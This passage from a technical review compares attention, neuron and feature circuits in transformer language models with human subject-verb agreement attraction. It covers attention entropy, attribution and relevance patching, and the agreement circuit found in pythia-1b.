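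Most of the studies below measure attention at the verb, which suits a comparison with readers. But a left-to-right model predicts the verb from the position before it, so an agreement circuit must act there.

### Attention entropy

To summarise how widely a head spreads its attention, Ryu and Lewis used attention entropy. If a_j is the weight on word j, then:

H = −Σ_j a_j log₂ a_j

Entropy is zero when one word gets all the weight and highest when every word gets the same. In the example, it rises from 0.53 bits with "cabinet" to 0.84 bits with "cabinets". Entropy is meant to predict interference, the difficulty people have retrieving an item when others in memory resemble it. Experimenters usually measure interference through reading times.

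Entropy can also rise simply because a sentence is longer. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, therefore divided it by its maximum. For the word at position i, they left out the weight on the word itself, rescaled the weights on the earlier words to add up to 1 (written p_j below), and calculated:

normalised entropy = −Σ_j p_j log₂ p_j / log₂(i − 1)

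In the example, "are" has five words before it, so the maximum entropy is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If the other words get no weight, the normalised values are 0.23 and 0.36.

Ryu and Lewis tested GPT-2, partly with sentences from Wagers and colleagues' experiments. A plural attractor lowered the surprisal of a wrong plural verb, consistent with people reading such verbs faster. In an attention head that usually attends from verbs to their subjects, attention was more diffuse when the sentence contained a noun similar to the subject, as retrieval theory predicts. In a 2022 talk, *Using Transformer Language Models to Integrate Surprisal, Entropy, and Working Memory Retrieval*, they reported that entropy predicts reading times independently of surprisal. Oh and Schuler describe that effect as not very strong.

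Their own version did better on one of two datasets. They calculated normalised entropy in the top layer of the smallest GPT-2 and used it to predict how long 181 people spent on each word of ten stories. Each one-standard-deviation increase in entropy went with 6.87 milliseconds of extra reading time, compared with 2.56 for surprisal in the same analysis. Entropy had no significant effect in eye-tracking data from ten people reading newspaper editorials.

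These results concern ordinary text and are hard to apply to attraction. Higher entropy goes with slower reading, but people read "are" faster after "the key to the cabinets" than after "the key to the cabinet", even though entropy should be higher after "cabinets". Retrieval theory needs a further assumption to explain this, for example that a reader who retrieves "cabinets" may miss the error and not spend time repairing it. Entropy also doesn't depend on which noun gets more weight. It would still be 0.84 bits if "cabinets" had 0.73 and "key" had 0.27, although a reader would then usually retrieve the wrong noun.

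### A model with one attention head

The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads. If each one performs a retrieval, the model performs 144 at every word, whereas in retrieval theories people perform only one or two. Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, therefore built a recurrent network with a single head. They trained 15 copies on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. Ten of these also learned to label each word's grammatical role, which made the head attend to subjects more often but didn't change the pattern of attraction.

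The test sentences came from a 2022 experiment by Laurinavichyute and von der Malsburg, in which people memorised a verb, read the beginning of a sentence, and judged whether the verb could plausibly continue it. Some verbs had the wrong number for the subject, as in "The drawer with the handles really open". Others made no sense with the subject, as in "The drawer with the knife really cuts", where "knife" is a semantic attractor because knives cut. To imitate the judgments, Timkey and Linzen calculated the subject's share of the verb's attention to the two nouns. A smaller share means a greater chance of missing the problem.

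| Attractor | Example | Drop in the subject's share | Drop in surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreement | The drawer with the handles really open | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| semantic | The drawer with the knife really cuts | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| both | The drawer with the knives really cut | 0.11 | 0.88 |

One attention head, with no hand-picked cues, reproduced the direction of both effects. The effects were also roughly additive, as they are in people, although the test for an interaction only just missed significance (p = 0.053). Their sizes matched less well. Agreement and semantic attractors affected people equally, but the agreement attractor had about twice the effect on the head's attention. Even without an attractor, the subject's share of attention was only 53–56%, while people correctly rejected the verb 75–90% of the time.

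Timkey and Linzen also examined the four GPT-2 heads that Ryu and Lewis had identified as tracking subjects. In head 4-3 (layer 4, head 3), an agreement attractor lowered the subject's share of attention by 0.09, and a semantic attractor had no reliable effect. In head 3-6, only the semantic attractor had a reliable effect. GPT-2's surprisal showed both effects, so neither head alone can account for it. GPT-2 has 144 heads, and a researcher can easily find one that resembles people on a particular contrast, so it is important to choose the head before looking at the attraction data.

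The name "subject head" also overstates how consistently the head picks out subjects. McGee and Blank (2024), in *Evidence Against Syntactic Encapsulation in Large Language Models*, searched GPT-2 for the head that best tracks subjects and found the same label, 4-3. Its largest weight fell on the subject for 67% of verbs, while always picking the word before the verb would find the subject 49% of the time. They then swapped words to make sentences implausible, as in "The beach at the surfer rescued a swimmer". In six of seven tests on specialised heads in GPT-2 and BERT, another transformer, implausibility reduced attention between the grammatically related words. People also combine grammar with meaning, so this result supports the comparison with human retrieval. It is also a reason to keep meaning constant when using these heads to study grammatical number.

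Restricting a model's memory doesn't always make it more like people. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* reports that transformers whose memory of earlier words fades learned language better, but that their surprisal predicted human reading times less accurately.

### Words or phrases in memory

In these models, the items in memory are single words or parts of words, while retrieval theories usually assume that people store phrases. *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2025) compares the two possibilities using Transformer Grammar, a model that generates a sentence together with its tree structure. The model compresses each completed phrase into one vector. Later words can attend to that vector but not to the words inside the phrase.

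They trained Transformer Grammar and an ordinary transformer, each with 252 million parameters, on 42 million tokens of newspaper text. They then used each model's normalised entropy to predict reading times for the same ten stories, after accounting for surprisal, word length and word frequency.

| Model | Items in memory | Extra reading time per standard deviation | Improvement in fit (log-likelihood) |
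|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Grammar | completed phrases, and words not yet in one | 2.91 ms | 96.3 |
| Ordinary transformer | words or parts of words | 1.77 ms | 35.2 |

Each model's entropy improved the predictions even when the other's was already included. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that people use both kinds of memory. Transformer Grammar did better at verbs, where readers need to retrieve a subject, and the ordinary transformer did better at possessive pronouns such as "her".

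Transformer Grammar had an advantage over human readers because it received the correct tree for every sentence, while readers have to work out the structure as they go. The benefit of compressing phrases is also uncertain. In a separate comparison, a version that processed the tree's symbols without compression did nearly as well (86.3 against 96.1), and results varied considerably between training runs. The evidence for structure in memory is therefore stronger than the evidence that each phrase is a single item.

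Yoshida and colleagues didn't test attraction, but their model predicts where it could arise. When the model reaches the verb, "the key to the cabinets" is already one item, so the model can't retrieve "cabinets" separately. Any attraction would have to arise while the model compresses the phrase, which is closer to percolation than to retrieval. In "The musicians who the reviewer praise", however, "the musicians" is still a separate item at the verb, so retrieval could cause the error. A difference in attraction between these two structures in Transformer Grammar would show that what counts as an item in memory affects where attraction can come from.

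### Ambiguous forms across languages

Turk and Neu tested sentences in which some of the nouns show syncretism, meaning that different grammatical forms of the same word look alike. Besides surprisal, they measured attention entropy to find out whether these ambiguous forms create more competition at the verb, as retrieval theory predicts.

They used BERT-style models for this. For each language, they chose the layer where the subject was most often among the five tokens the verb attended to most, and averaged attention over all heads in that layer. Even in these layers, the subject was in the top five for only 48% (German) to 69% (Russian) of verbs. The table shows how much a plural attractor raised entropy at a wrong plural verb, with standard errors in brackets.

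| Language | Ambiguous form | Unambiguous form |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.095 (0.042) | 0.002 (0.049) |
| German | 0.007 (0.017) | 0.008 (0.018) |
| Russian | 0.029 (0.070) | −0.010 (0.053) |
| Turkish | 0.016 (0.030) | 0.017 (0.031) |

Only the English result for ambiguous forms is more than twice its standard error. Turk and Neu call entropy the weaker signal. Averaging over a whole layer may hide an effect in one or two specialised heads. Because the surprisal values came from separate GPT-2-style models, even a perfect match between the two measures couldn't show that attention produced the surprisal.

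### Whether attention weights show causes

The main objection to all of this work is that attention weights show where a head takes information from, but not how that information affects the model's output. A head can put a large weight on a word whose value vector is close to zero. Later components may not use what the head adds, or other heads may supply the same information. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites Serrano and Smith (2019), who showed that attention patterns don't reliably indicate causal importance, and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), who distinguished plausible explanations from ones that are faithful to the model.

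Oh and Schuler addressed part of the objection by multiplying each weight by the length of the vector the head would add for that word, so words that contribute almost nothing no longer count for much. This generally improved their predictions of reading times, and the 6.87-millisecond effect comes from this version. The adjusted weight still measures only what the head adds, not whether the rest of the model uses it.

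Researchers who want to explain reading can also reasonably reply that they are proposing an algorithm for people. If attention entropy predicts reading times, it may be useful to them whatever the head does in GPT-2. But this doesn't help anyone check a circuit against human data. A model also doesn't need attention to fit human data well, since *Revenge of the Fallen?* (2024) found that recurrent models can match transformers at predicting measures of human comprehension.

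Interventions provide more direct support. Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, gave models pairs of prompts about different facts and swapped parts of the attention calculation between them. Swapping only the values was enough to make models answer as if they had received the other prompt, which fits the idea that values carry the content. *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths* made heads that follow grammatical relations attend equally to every word. In GPT-2 XL, this lowered accuracy on a grammar test by 1.35 percentage points for heads that directly link related words, 4.81 points for heads that link them through intermediate words, and 7.11 points for a combined selection. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads lowered accuracy less in all three cases.

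The closest test of Ryu and Lewis's own heads gave a weaker result. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) used 48 sentence beginnings such as "The flower by the bed is", which could continue with "blooming", describing the flower, or "made", describing the bed. At "is", they forced all four heads to attend only to "bed". If these heads determine what GPT-2 treats as the subject, the model should then prefer "made".

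They scored the preference from 0, where GPT-2 behaves as if "bed" were the only noun, to 1, where it behaves as if "flower" were. The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so GPT-2 still favoured the real subject. They then compared the four subject heads with random sets of four heads. The random sets had a larger effect on this score in 12.3% of simulations, too many to conclude that the subject heads have an unusually large effect. When they measured the effect on GPT-2's predictions for every possible next word, the figure was 3.5%, below their 5% threshold.

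The averages depend somewhat on two of the 46 sentences in this analysis, which originally scored about 4. Without them, the starting average would be 0.79. Both nouns were singular, so the experiment tested meaning after the verb, not the choice between "is" and "are". Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that these four heads alone retrieve the subject. Timkey and Linzen suggest that other parts of GPT-2 carry the same information, or that the heads mattered more earlier in training.

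### Interventions that would test the comparison

To test whether attention causes agreement errors, a researcher has to intervene before the verb and measure the agreement gap. Sentences like "The key to the cabinets unsurprisingly" are convenient, because the last word is the same whether the attractor is singular or plural. If a head at that position used the weights from the earlier example, copying them between the two versions would have these effects:

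| Weights copied from | Attractor in the sentence | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| SS | cabinet | −1.00 |
| SP | cabinet | −1.00 |
| SS | cabinets | −0.76 |
| SP | cabinets | −0.46 |

Giving the SP sentence the SS weights moves the output from −0.46 to −0.76, just over half the way back to −1. This shift is the part of the attraction that comes from extra attention to a plural noun. The rest would occur even if the weights never changed, because the head always takes in some of the attractor's number. Under Marking and Morphing, copying the weights should change nothing, so the test can distinguish that theory from retrieval.

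A simpler option is to stop the head from attending to the attractor. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) blocked attention in Qwen3-14B, on a task unrelated to agreement, by removing chosen words from one head's softmax, which increased the weights on the other words. The head's effect depended on the words it attended to. But when the researchers replaced one of those words, the choice of replacement made no detectable difference, so the head may not have been using the word's identity. Blocking "cabinets" could likewise reduce errors for reasons unrelated to its being plural, so the same block with "cabinet" is a necessary control.

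Each correlation needs its own intervention:

| Correlation | Intervention | Result that would support a causal claim |
|---|---|---|
| A similar noun makes a subject head's attention more diffuse (Ryu and Lewis) | copy the SS weights into the SP sentence, at the word before the verb | the agreement gap moves towards its SS value, and more than with random heads |
| Different GPT-2 heads show agreement and semantic attraction (Timkey and Linzen) | at the verb, block each head's access to the attractor | head 4-3 affects only later predictions that depend on number, and head 3-6 only those that depend on meaning |
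| Entropy predicts reading times (Oh and Schuler) | have people read sentences matched for surprisal but not for entropy | slower reading when entropy is higher |
| Entropy over phrases predicts reading times better than entropy over words (Yoshida and colleagues) | let the verb's position in Transformer Grammar attend to words inside completed phrases | attraction from "cabinets" increases |
| Ambiguous attractors raise entropy in English (Turk and Neu) | in the model that supplies the surprisal, copy weights from the ambiguous to the unambiguous version before the verb | the wrong verb becomes more probable |

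## Locating the components that carry grammatical number

Before blocking or copying a head's attention, researchers need a head to test. They can find candidates through circuit discovery. They score every component of a model by its effect on agreement, keep those with the largest effects, and check them with further interventions.

### From a sentence pair to a circuit

A search starts from a minimal pair, two sentence beginnings that differ only in the number of the head noun, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". Researchers choose nouns that are single tokens so that the two beginnings line up and the model's activity can be swapped between them at each position. One pair can't separate number from the other properties of the word "key", so researchers generate hundreds of pairs from templates. Yao and colleagues used 400 pairs to find components and another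 192 to test them, with beginnings such as "The guard near the doctors". The second noun, called the attractor, was singular in half of the cases and plural in the other half.

The metric is usually the agreement gap. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, call the change in the metric under activation patching a component's indirect effect:

indirect effect = m(sentence 1, with the component's activity from sentence 2) − m(sentence 1)

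If patching one attention head lowers the gap for "The key to the cabinet" from 5 bits to 1, the head's indirect effect is −4 bits.

Testing every component this way is slow. The model pythia-1b, which Yao and colleagues studied most closely, has only 128 attention heads but 131,072 MLP neurons at each position. A five-token beginning therefore involves more than 650,000 neurons, and each one needs its own run for every sentence pair. Most searches use gradients instead. A gradient is the rate at which the metric changes when a component's activity changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the network gives the gradients of all components at once. Attribution patching uses them to estimate the indirect effect:

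estimated effect = gradient × (activity on sentence 2 − activity on sentence 1)

The estimate is accurate only if the metric changes at a constant rate between the two activities. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 for "key" and 3 for "keys". The gap stays at 3 bits until the activity reaches 1, then falls by 2 bits for each further unit. The true effect is −4 bits, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two activities. With the ten points that Marks and colleagues use, the estimate here is −4.2 bits.

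*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which addresses a different source of error without the extra points. It changes how the backward pass treats certain operations, such as layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose the stream were a single number, 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and normalisation divided it by its size. Patching would change the result from 1 to −1. But nudging the stream from 1 to 1.1 leaves the result at 1, so the gradient is zero and attribution patching misses the effect. RelP treats the divisor as a constant, which gives the correct change of −2. It does the same for attention weights and for the gates that switch neurons on and off. It would not help with the neuron in the previous example if the flat stretch came from a later neuron that is switched off for "key",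 because RelP would keep that neuron off.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on a task other than agreement, naming the indirect object of a sentence. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention. On agreement in the small model Pythia-70M, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those found with integrated gradients.

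Two other algorithms that often appear in this literature score the edges between components. ACDC (automated circuit discovery; Conmy et al., 2023) measures each edge's effect by patching it, while EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients; Hanna et al., 2024) estimates the effects.

| Method | How it obtains a score | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | patches the activity and measures the result | many separate runs | too slow for large numbers of components |
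| Attribution patching | gradient at one point | two forward runs and one backward | fails when the response is not a straight line |
| EAP-IG | gradients averaged over several points | grows with the number of points | still an approximation |
| RelP | gradient with some operations held constant | two forward runs and one backward | the researcher must choose suitable rules for each architecture |

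The researcher then discards every component below a threshold, which can apply to the score or to its absolute size. The choice matters for a study of errors because a component that pushes the model towards the wrong verb has a score with the opposite sign from one that helps, so a threshold that keeps only helpful components will drop it. Marks and colleagues use the absolute size. The scores are estimates, and Yao and colleagues treat theirs only as a source of hypotheses, which they test by ablating or swapping the chosen components together.

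### Early evidence from individual neurons

Researchers had already found units for grammatical number in recurrent networks. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) then studied transformers in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*. They tested five sizes of GPT-2, as well as Transformer-XL and XLNet, on six sentence structures with 300 beginnings each.

They first measured how much the model's preference changes when the subject's number does. For one pair of sentences, their total effect is:

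total effect = (odds of the correct verb after the singular subject) × (odds of the correct verb after the plural subject) − 1

The logarithm of the product is the sum of the two agreement gaps, so a total effect of 1,000 means the gaps add up to about 10 bits. In GPT-2, the averages were between 1,000 and 5,000 when the verb came directly after its subject. They were higher with an adverb in between and lower with a prepositional phrase or relative clause. Finlayson and colleagues averaged the effects rather than their logarithms, so a few sentences on which the model was very confident can dominate these figures.

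Finlayson and colleagues then swapped the activity of one neuron at a time. When the subject was next to the verb, the effects of the strongest neurons grew steadily towards the last layers. When even a single adverb separated them, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. They concluded that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL use two mechanisms, one for adjacent words and one for separated words, whereas XLNet uses one for both.

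Such a contrast could arise from a single way of computing agreement. When the subject is the last word before the verb, its number is already at the position where the model predicts the verb, and neurons in late layers can act on the output directly. When other words come between the subject and the verb, attention first has to move the number to that position, and a change at the subject's position after that has no effect.

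Neurons also overlapped more between structures that linguists would call similar. In GPT-2 Medium, the overlap matched expected similarity most closely in layer 21 of 24, although picking the best layer overstates the overall match. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Mueller, Xia and Linzen, 2022) found the same two patterns across layers in models trained on several languages. It also tested whether the neurons simply track common word pairs, and found almost no overlap between the strongest agreement neurons and those that mattered for frequent adjective-noun pairs.

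Finlayson and colleagues came closest to studying errors when they separated their results by attractor number. For a given subject, GPT-2 Medium preferred the correct verb more strongly when the attractor matched the subject in number. The preference was also stronger after plural subjects than after singular ones in every structure. This difference between plural and singular subjects could be the frequency bias described earlier, since their sentences used content verbs. They suggest that future work examine the model's wrong predictions to find out how the same mechanisms fail.

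### A number signal shared by English and Spanish

Finlayson and colleagues got no consistent results for attention heads, but Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found one in Gemma 2B that mattered for agreement. They used English pairs such as "The executive that embarrassed the manager" and "The executives that embarrassed the manager". They patched activity from the singular version into the plural one and measured how far the model's preference moved from "have" to "has".

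At the last position, head 7 in layer 13 (L13 H7) had the largest effect. L17 H4 had a smaller positive effect, and L17 H7 had a negative one. L17 H4 focuses on the subject noun, so someone looking for the head that attends most to the subject would probably have picked it and missed L13 H7, which spreads its attention widely over the sentence. L13 H7 doesn't need to attend to the noun itself because words after the subject, including "that" and "embarrassed", had already taken in information from it in the middle layers.

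Downstream, one MLP neuron in layer 13 contributed most. When its activity is positive it raises the probability of "are" and "were", and when it is negative it raises that of "is", "has" and "was". (Gemma's neurons, unlike those in many models, can take large negative values.)

Ferrando and Costa-jussà found the same heads and neuron using the Spanish pairs, such as "El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante" and "Los ingenieros que ayudaron al cantante". They then took L13 H7's outputs on 50 English sentences and found the direction in which those outputs varied most, which separated singular from plural subjects. Adding this direction to the head's output on Spanish sentences changed the predicted verb from singular to plural, and subtracting it did the reverse. The model's other top predictions hardly changed.

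This is strong evidence that the two languages share a signal for number, because the direction came from one language and controlled the verb in the other. It is weaker evidence of where the signal starts in Spanish, because the article, the noun and the first verb all change between the two sentences, and the head could be picking up number from any of them. The study reports average preferences and does not examine errors.

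### Features and the boundaries of phrases

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a circuit of neurons hard to interpret. Marks and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders. These are small networks, trained separately, that rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

activity = Σ_i f_i × v_i + constant + error

Each direction v_i is a feature, f_i is how active that feature is on the current input, and the error is whatever the sum leaves out. They scored features and error terms for their effect on agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using four of Finlayson and colleagues' sentence structures.

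About 100 features and error terms accounted for most of Pythia-70M's preference for the correct verb, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. The corresponding figures for Gemma-2-2B were 500 features and error terms and 50,000 neurons. The comparison is biased towards features, because each error term counts as one item even though it is a whole vector. Removing the error terms in the residual stream sharply reduced performance. Yao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Arora and colleagues in which circuits of MLP neurons were as small as circuits of features, so a compact account may not require features.

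To see what the features do, Marks and colleagues labelled smaller circuits for sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees", with 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B. Some features detect the subject's number, some detect the beginning or end of a prepositional phrase or relative clause, and others promote singular or plural verbs. At the end of the clause, attention moves the subject's number to the last position. In each model, the circuits for prepositional phrases and relative clauses share more than 85% of their features. The labelled circuits are at best a rough outline of the mechanism, because they explain only about a fifth of the models' preference for the correct verb form.

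The features in Gemma-2-2B that Marks and colleagues call noun phrase number trackers are particularly relevant to attraction. The example they show is active throughout a phrase whose head noun is plural, except on a singular noun phrase inside it. Such trackers promote plural verbs, especially at the phrase's last word. In "The keys to the cabinet", the tracker should therefore be off at "cabinet", where the model has to predict the verb, while in "The keys to the cabinets" it could stay on. Losing that support for the plural verb would shrink the agreement gap in PS, which is a form of attraction that doesn't require the attractor to promote "is". A singular tracker that behaved the same way would produce attraction in SP.

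Marks and colleagues did not compare these conditions. Their diagrams also mark features that favour the wrong verb, but the researchers did not check whether these features are more active in the sentences the models get wrong.

### Units shared by different kinds of agreement

Like verbs, determiners and pronouns agree with other words. In "these keys", the determiner agrees with the noun, and in "the girls hurt themselves", the pronoun agrees with its antecedent. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) asked whether models use the same parts to handle these types of agreement. They borrowed a method from neuroscience, where researchers locate brain regions for faces by comparing responses to faces with responses to other objects.

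They used 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each of 67 grammatical phenomena in English. For each phenomenon, they recorded the size of every unit's activity in the residual stream at the last token and picked the 1% of units that differed most between the two kinds of sentence. They did this in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

The selection was fairly stable, with 63% to 95% of the units recurring when it was repeated on the other half of the sentences. Phenomena within subject–verb agreement shared 40% of their units on average. The overlap was 15% to 23% between different types of agreement and 6% to 8% between agreement and other phenomena. Chance would give about 1%. The pattern was similar in Russian and Chinese. In a multilingual model, languages with more similar grammar also shared more units for subject–verb agreement.

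The case for units specific to agreement is weaker than these comparisons suggest. As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs so that sentences changed in meaning but stayed grammatical. The units that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, only slightly less than the lowest overlap between types of agreement. The causal evidence also varies by model. Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units, but the drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe their analyses as primarily correlational.

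Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured activity at the end of a sentence, after any wrong verb had appeared. Their measurement is closer to a reader noticing the error in "The key to the cabinets are" than to a speaker choosing "are", so a unit they found may play no part in predicting the verb. They report how ablation changes accuracy but not which sentences the intact models get wrong.

### Necessity and sufficiency in pythia-1b

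Yao and colleagues provide the most detailed account so far of how number gets from a subject to its verb. They measure a circuit's importance in two ways. Let G_b be the average agreement gap on the original sentences and G_s the average on their partners, with the original sentence's verb counted as correct in both. G_s is therefore negative for a model that gets agreement right. Then:

necessity = (G_b − G_ablated) / G_b

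sufficiency = (G_b − G_swapped) / (G_b − G_s)

G_ablated is the gap after replacing the circuit's activity with its average over many sentences. G_swapped is the gap when the model processes the original sentence but the circuit has its activity from the partner. Their results for the finished circuit were:

| Run | Agreement gap (natural logarithms) |
|---|---|
| Original sentence, intact model | +3.48 |
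| Original sentence, circuit ablated | +0.76 |
| Original sentence, circuit's activity from the partner | −2.29 |
| Partner sentence, intact model | −3.48 |

Necessity is (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48, or 78%. Sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 83%. In the intact model, the correct verb is about 32 times as likely as the other verb. Swapping the circuit's activity makes the other verb about 10 times as likely as the correct one.

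In the sufficiency test, the rest of the model still runs on the original sentence, so the result shows that the circuit can override it, but not that the circuit could produce agreement alone. Faithfulness is a stricter test of that because it requires ablating everything else. Yao and colleagues chose sufficiency because it is hard to decide what counts as "everything else", especially for a single component. Both formulas divide by a gap, so they become unstable when the gap is close to zero, which is why Yao and colleagues leave out the earliest stages of training. Sentences that are likely to cause errors also have small gaps, so for those it is better to report the gaps themselves.

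### The 18 neurons and one head

To build the circuit, Yao and colleagues took neurons with high RelP scores and added a few by hand that seemed to write number information. This gave 21 candidates, from which they removed the three that mattered least. The result has three stages:

1. Ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 respond to a plural subject.
2. One attention head, L13 H7, carries the number to the position where the model predicts the verb. (The match with the label of the head in Gemma 2B is a coincidence.)
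3. Eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 raise or lower the probability of singular and plural verbs.

The ten subject neurons are all plural detectors. One in layer 5, for example, has an average activity of 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on words that aren't nouns. So at this stage, the circuit represents a singular subject by the absence of a plural signal. Several theories of human attraction explain why plural attractors cause more errors by assuming that people represent singular the same way. A transformer applies the same MLP weights at every position, so a plural attractor probably activates many of these neurons too. But the circuit leaves out the early layers at the attractor, and even if the neurons do activate there, their signal may not reach the verb.

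Swapping L13 H7 alone had a sufficiency of 68%. Yao and colleagues then looked for a smaller channel within the head using distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction in a component's activity so that swapping only that direction changes the output as intended. The head's output has 256 dimensions before it returns to the residual stream. A single dimension had a necessity and a sufficiency of 71%, and the other 255 together had almost no effect.

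A one-dimensional channel can hold only one value. If the attractor's number also passed through it, the readout neurons would receive a mixture of the subject's number and the attractor's, much like the sum in Marking and Morphing. But the search varied only the subject's number, so the attractor's number could be in the other dimensions or bypass this head.

L13 H7 takes the number mostly from the subject, but it also takes about half as much from the preposition, such as "near" in "The guard near the doctors". The preposition comes before the attractor, so the attractor can't have altered the copy of the subject's number there. If a distorted copy explains this model's errors, it must be another copy later in the sentence.

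Of the eight readout neurons, three favour the correct verb. One of them is active after plural subjects and promotes "are", "were" and "have", while the other two are active after singular subjects and promote singular verbs. The remaining five favour the wrong verb, and ablating all of them raises the average gap by about 25%. These five are obvious candidates for causing the model's errors, since an effect too small to matter when the gap is large could reverse the preference when the gap is small. Yao and colleagues report only the neurons' average effect.

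Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit is only part of the mechanism. Another head, L15 H2, carries some number information, and so do neurons at the preposition. They compared the circuit only with the layers it belongs to, about 115,000 neurons plus L13 H7, which together had 83% necessity and 88% sufficiency. The circuit does nearly as well with about one in 6,000 of those neurons. They also excluded the first MLP layer at the subject, because ablating it badly disrupted the model. That layer may be where the model first detects that a noun is plural, in which case the circuit only passes the result on.

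### Transfer to other sentences

Yao and colleagues found the circuit using prepositional phrases, then tested it without changes on other material:

| Test | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause, subject first | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause, object first | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
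| No attractor | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |
| New subject nouns | The nurse near the doctors | not reported | 82% |
| Added adverb | The guard near the doctors often | not reported | 42% |

Sufficiency also stayed between 81% and 88% with added adjectives or an opening phrase, and was 85% with new verbs, such as "runs" and "run". The circuit therefore does not depend on particular words or on the subject's position in the sentence.

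But the relative clauses contained only singular attractors. They include PS sentences ("The guards that liked the doctor") but no sentences from the SP condition, where people make the most errors. The high figures for relative clauses are therefore not evidence that the circuit handles plural attractors in them.

The circuit fails most clearly on sentences with an adverb before the verb. The full model does well on these sentences, with a gap of 3.70, but swapping the circuit only reduces the gap to 0.56 instead of reversing it. Yao and colleagues suspect that the eight readout neurons work only directly after a noun phrase, and that other neurons take over after an adverb. This limits which human materials researchers can use to test the circuit. Von der Malsburg and Padó's sentences with prepositional phrases, for example, all have an adverb before the verb. If the circuit failed to reproduce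 the model's errors on them, the adverb would be enough to explain the failure. Researchers would have to remove the adverb or first find the readout neurons that work after one.

### Changes during training

Yao and colleagues also repeated the search at several points in training. At each point, they found the smallest number of subject neurons that together reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency, and they rated each head by the lower of its two scores.

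| Training step | Subject neurons needed | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | below 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, the model already chose the right verb for both sentences in 99.0% of pairs. Its accuracy was 94.8% at the end, and the average gap rose only from 3.21 to 3.48. Over the same period, the main route for number moved from L15 H7 to L13 H7. Many of the same neurons stayed important but began to send their information through the new head. The three most important heads also changed between step 2,000 and the end in all ten training runs of a smaller model, pythia-410m, which started from different random weights.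 The leading head changed in six of those runs.

This agrees with a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues, which Yao and colleagues cite. It found that a model's general method for agreement stays stable during training while the components that carry it out change. A circuit therefore describes one model at one point in training. A model's average accuracy and gap are weak evidence of which components it uses, since quite different sets produced similar figures here.

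### What the studies report about errors

These studies mostly explain how models get agreement right. The table lists what each one reports that bears on mistakes.

| Study | Models | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues | GPT-2, Transformer-XL, XLNet | preferences by attractor number; leaves wrong predictions to future work |
| Mueller and colleagues | multilingual and single-language models | average effects of neurons |
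| Ferrando and Costa-jussà | Gemma 2B | average preferences; no analysis of errors |
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B | features that favour the wrong verb; no analysis of errors |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | Pythia-70M | average faithfulness; no analysis of errors |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | seven models | accuracy before and after ablation; no analysis of the intact models' errors |
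| Yao and colleagues | pythia-1b, pythia-410m | the final model's errors involve attractors of the opposite number |

Yao and colleagues mention the errors only in a footnote, where they suggest that the models may be showing attraction. The final pythia-1b scored 94.8% on 192 pairs, so it got about ten wrong, compared with two at step 2,000. Every pair contains one sentence whose nouns match and one whose nouns don't, so by their account the model failed on the second kind. They didn't report how many of those failures were SP and how many were PS, or test whether the circuit makes the same mistakes.

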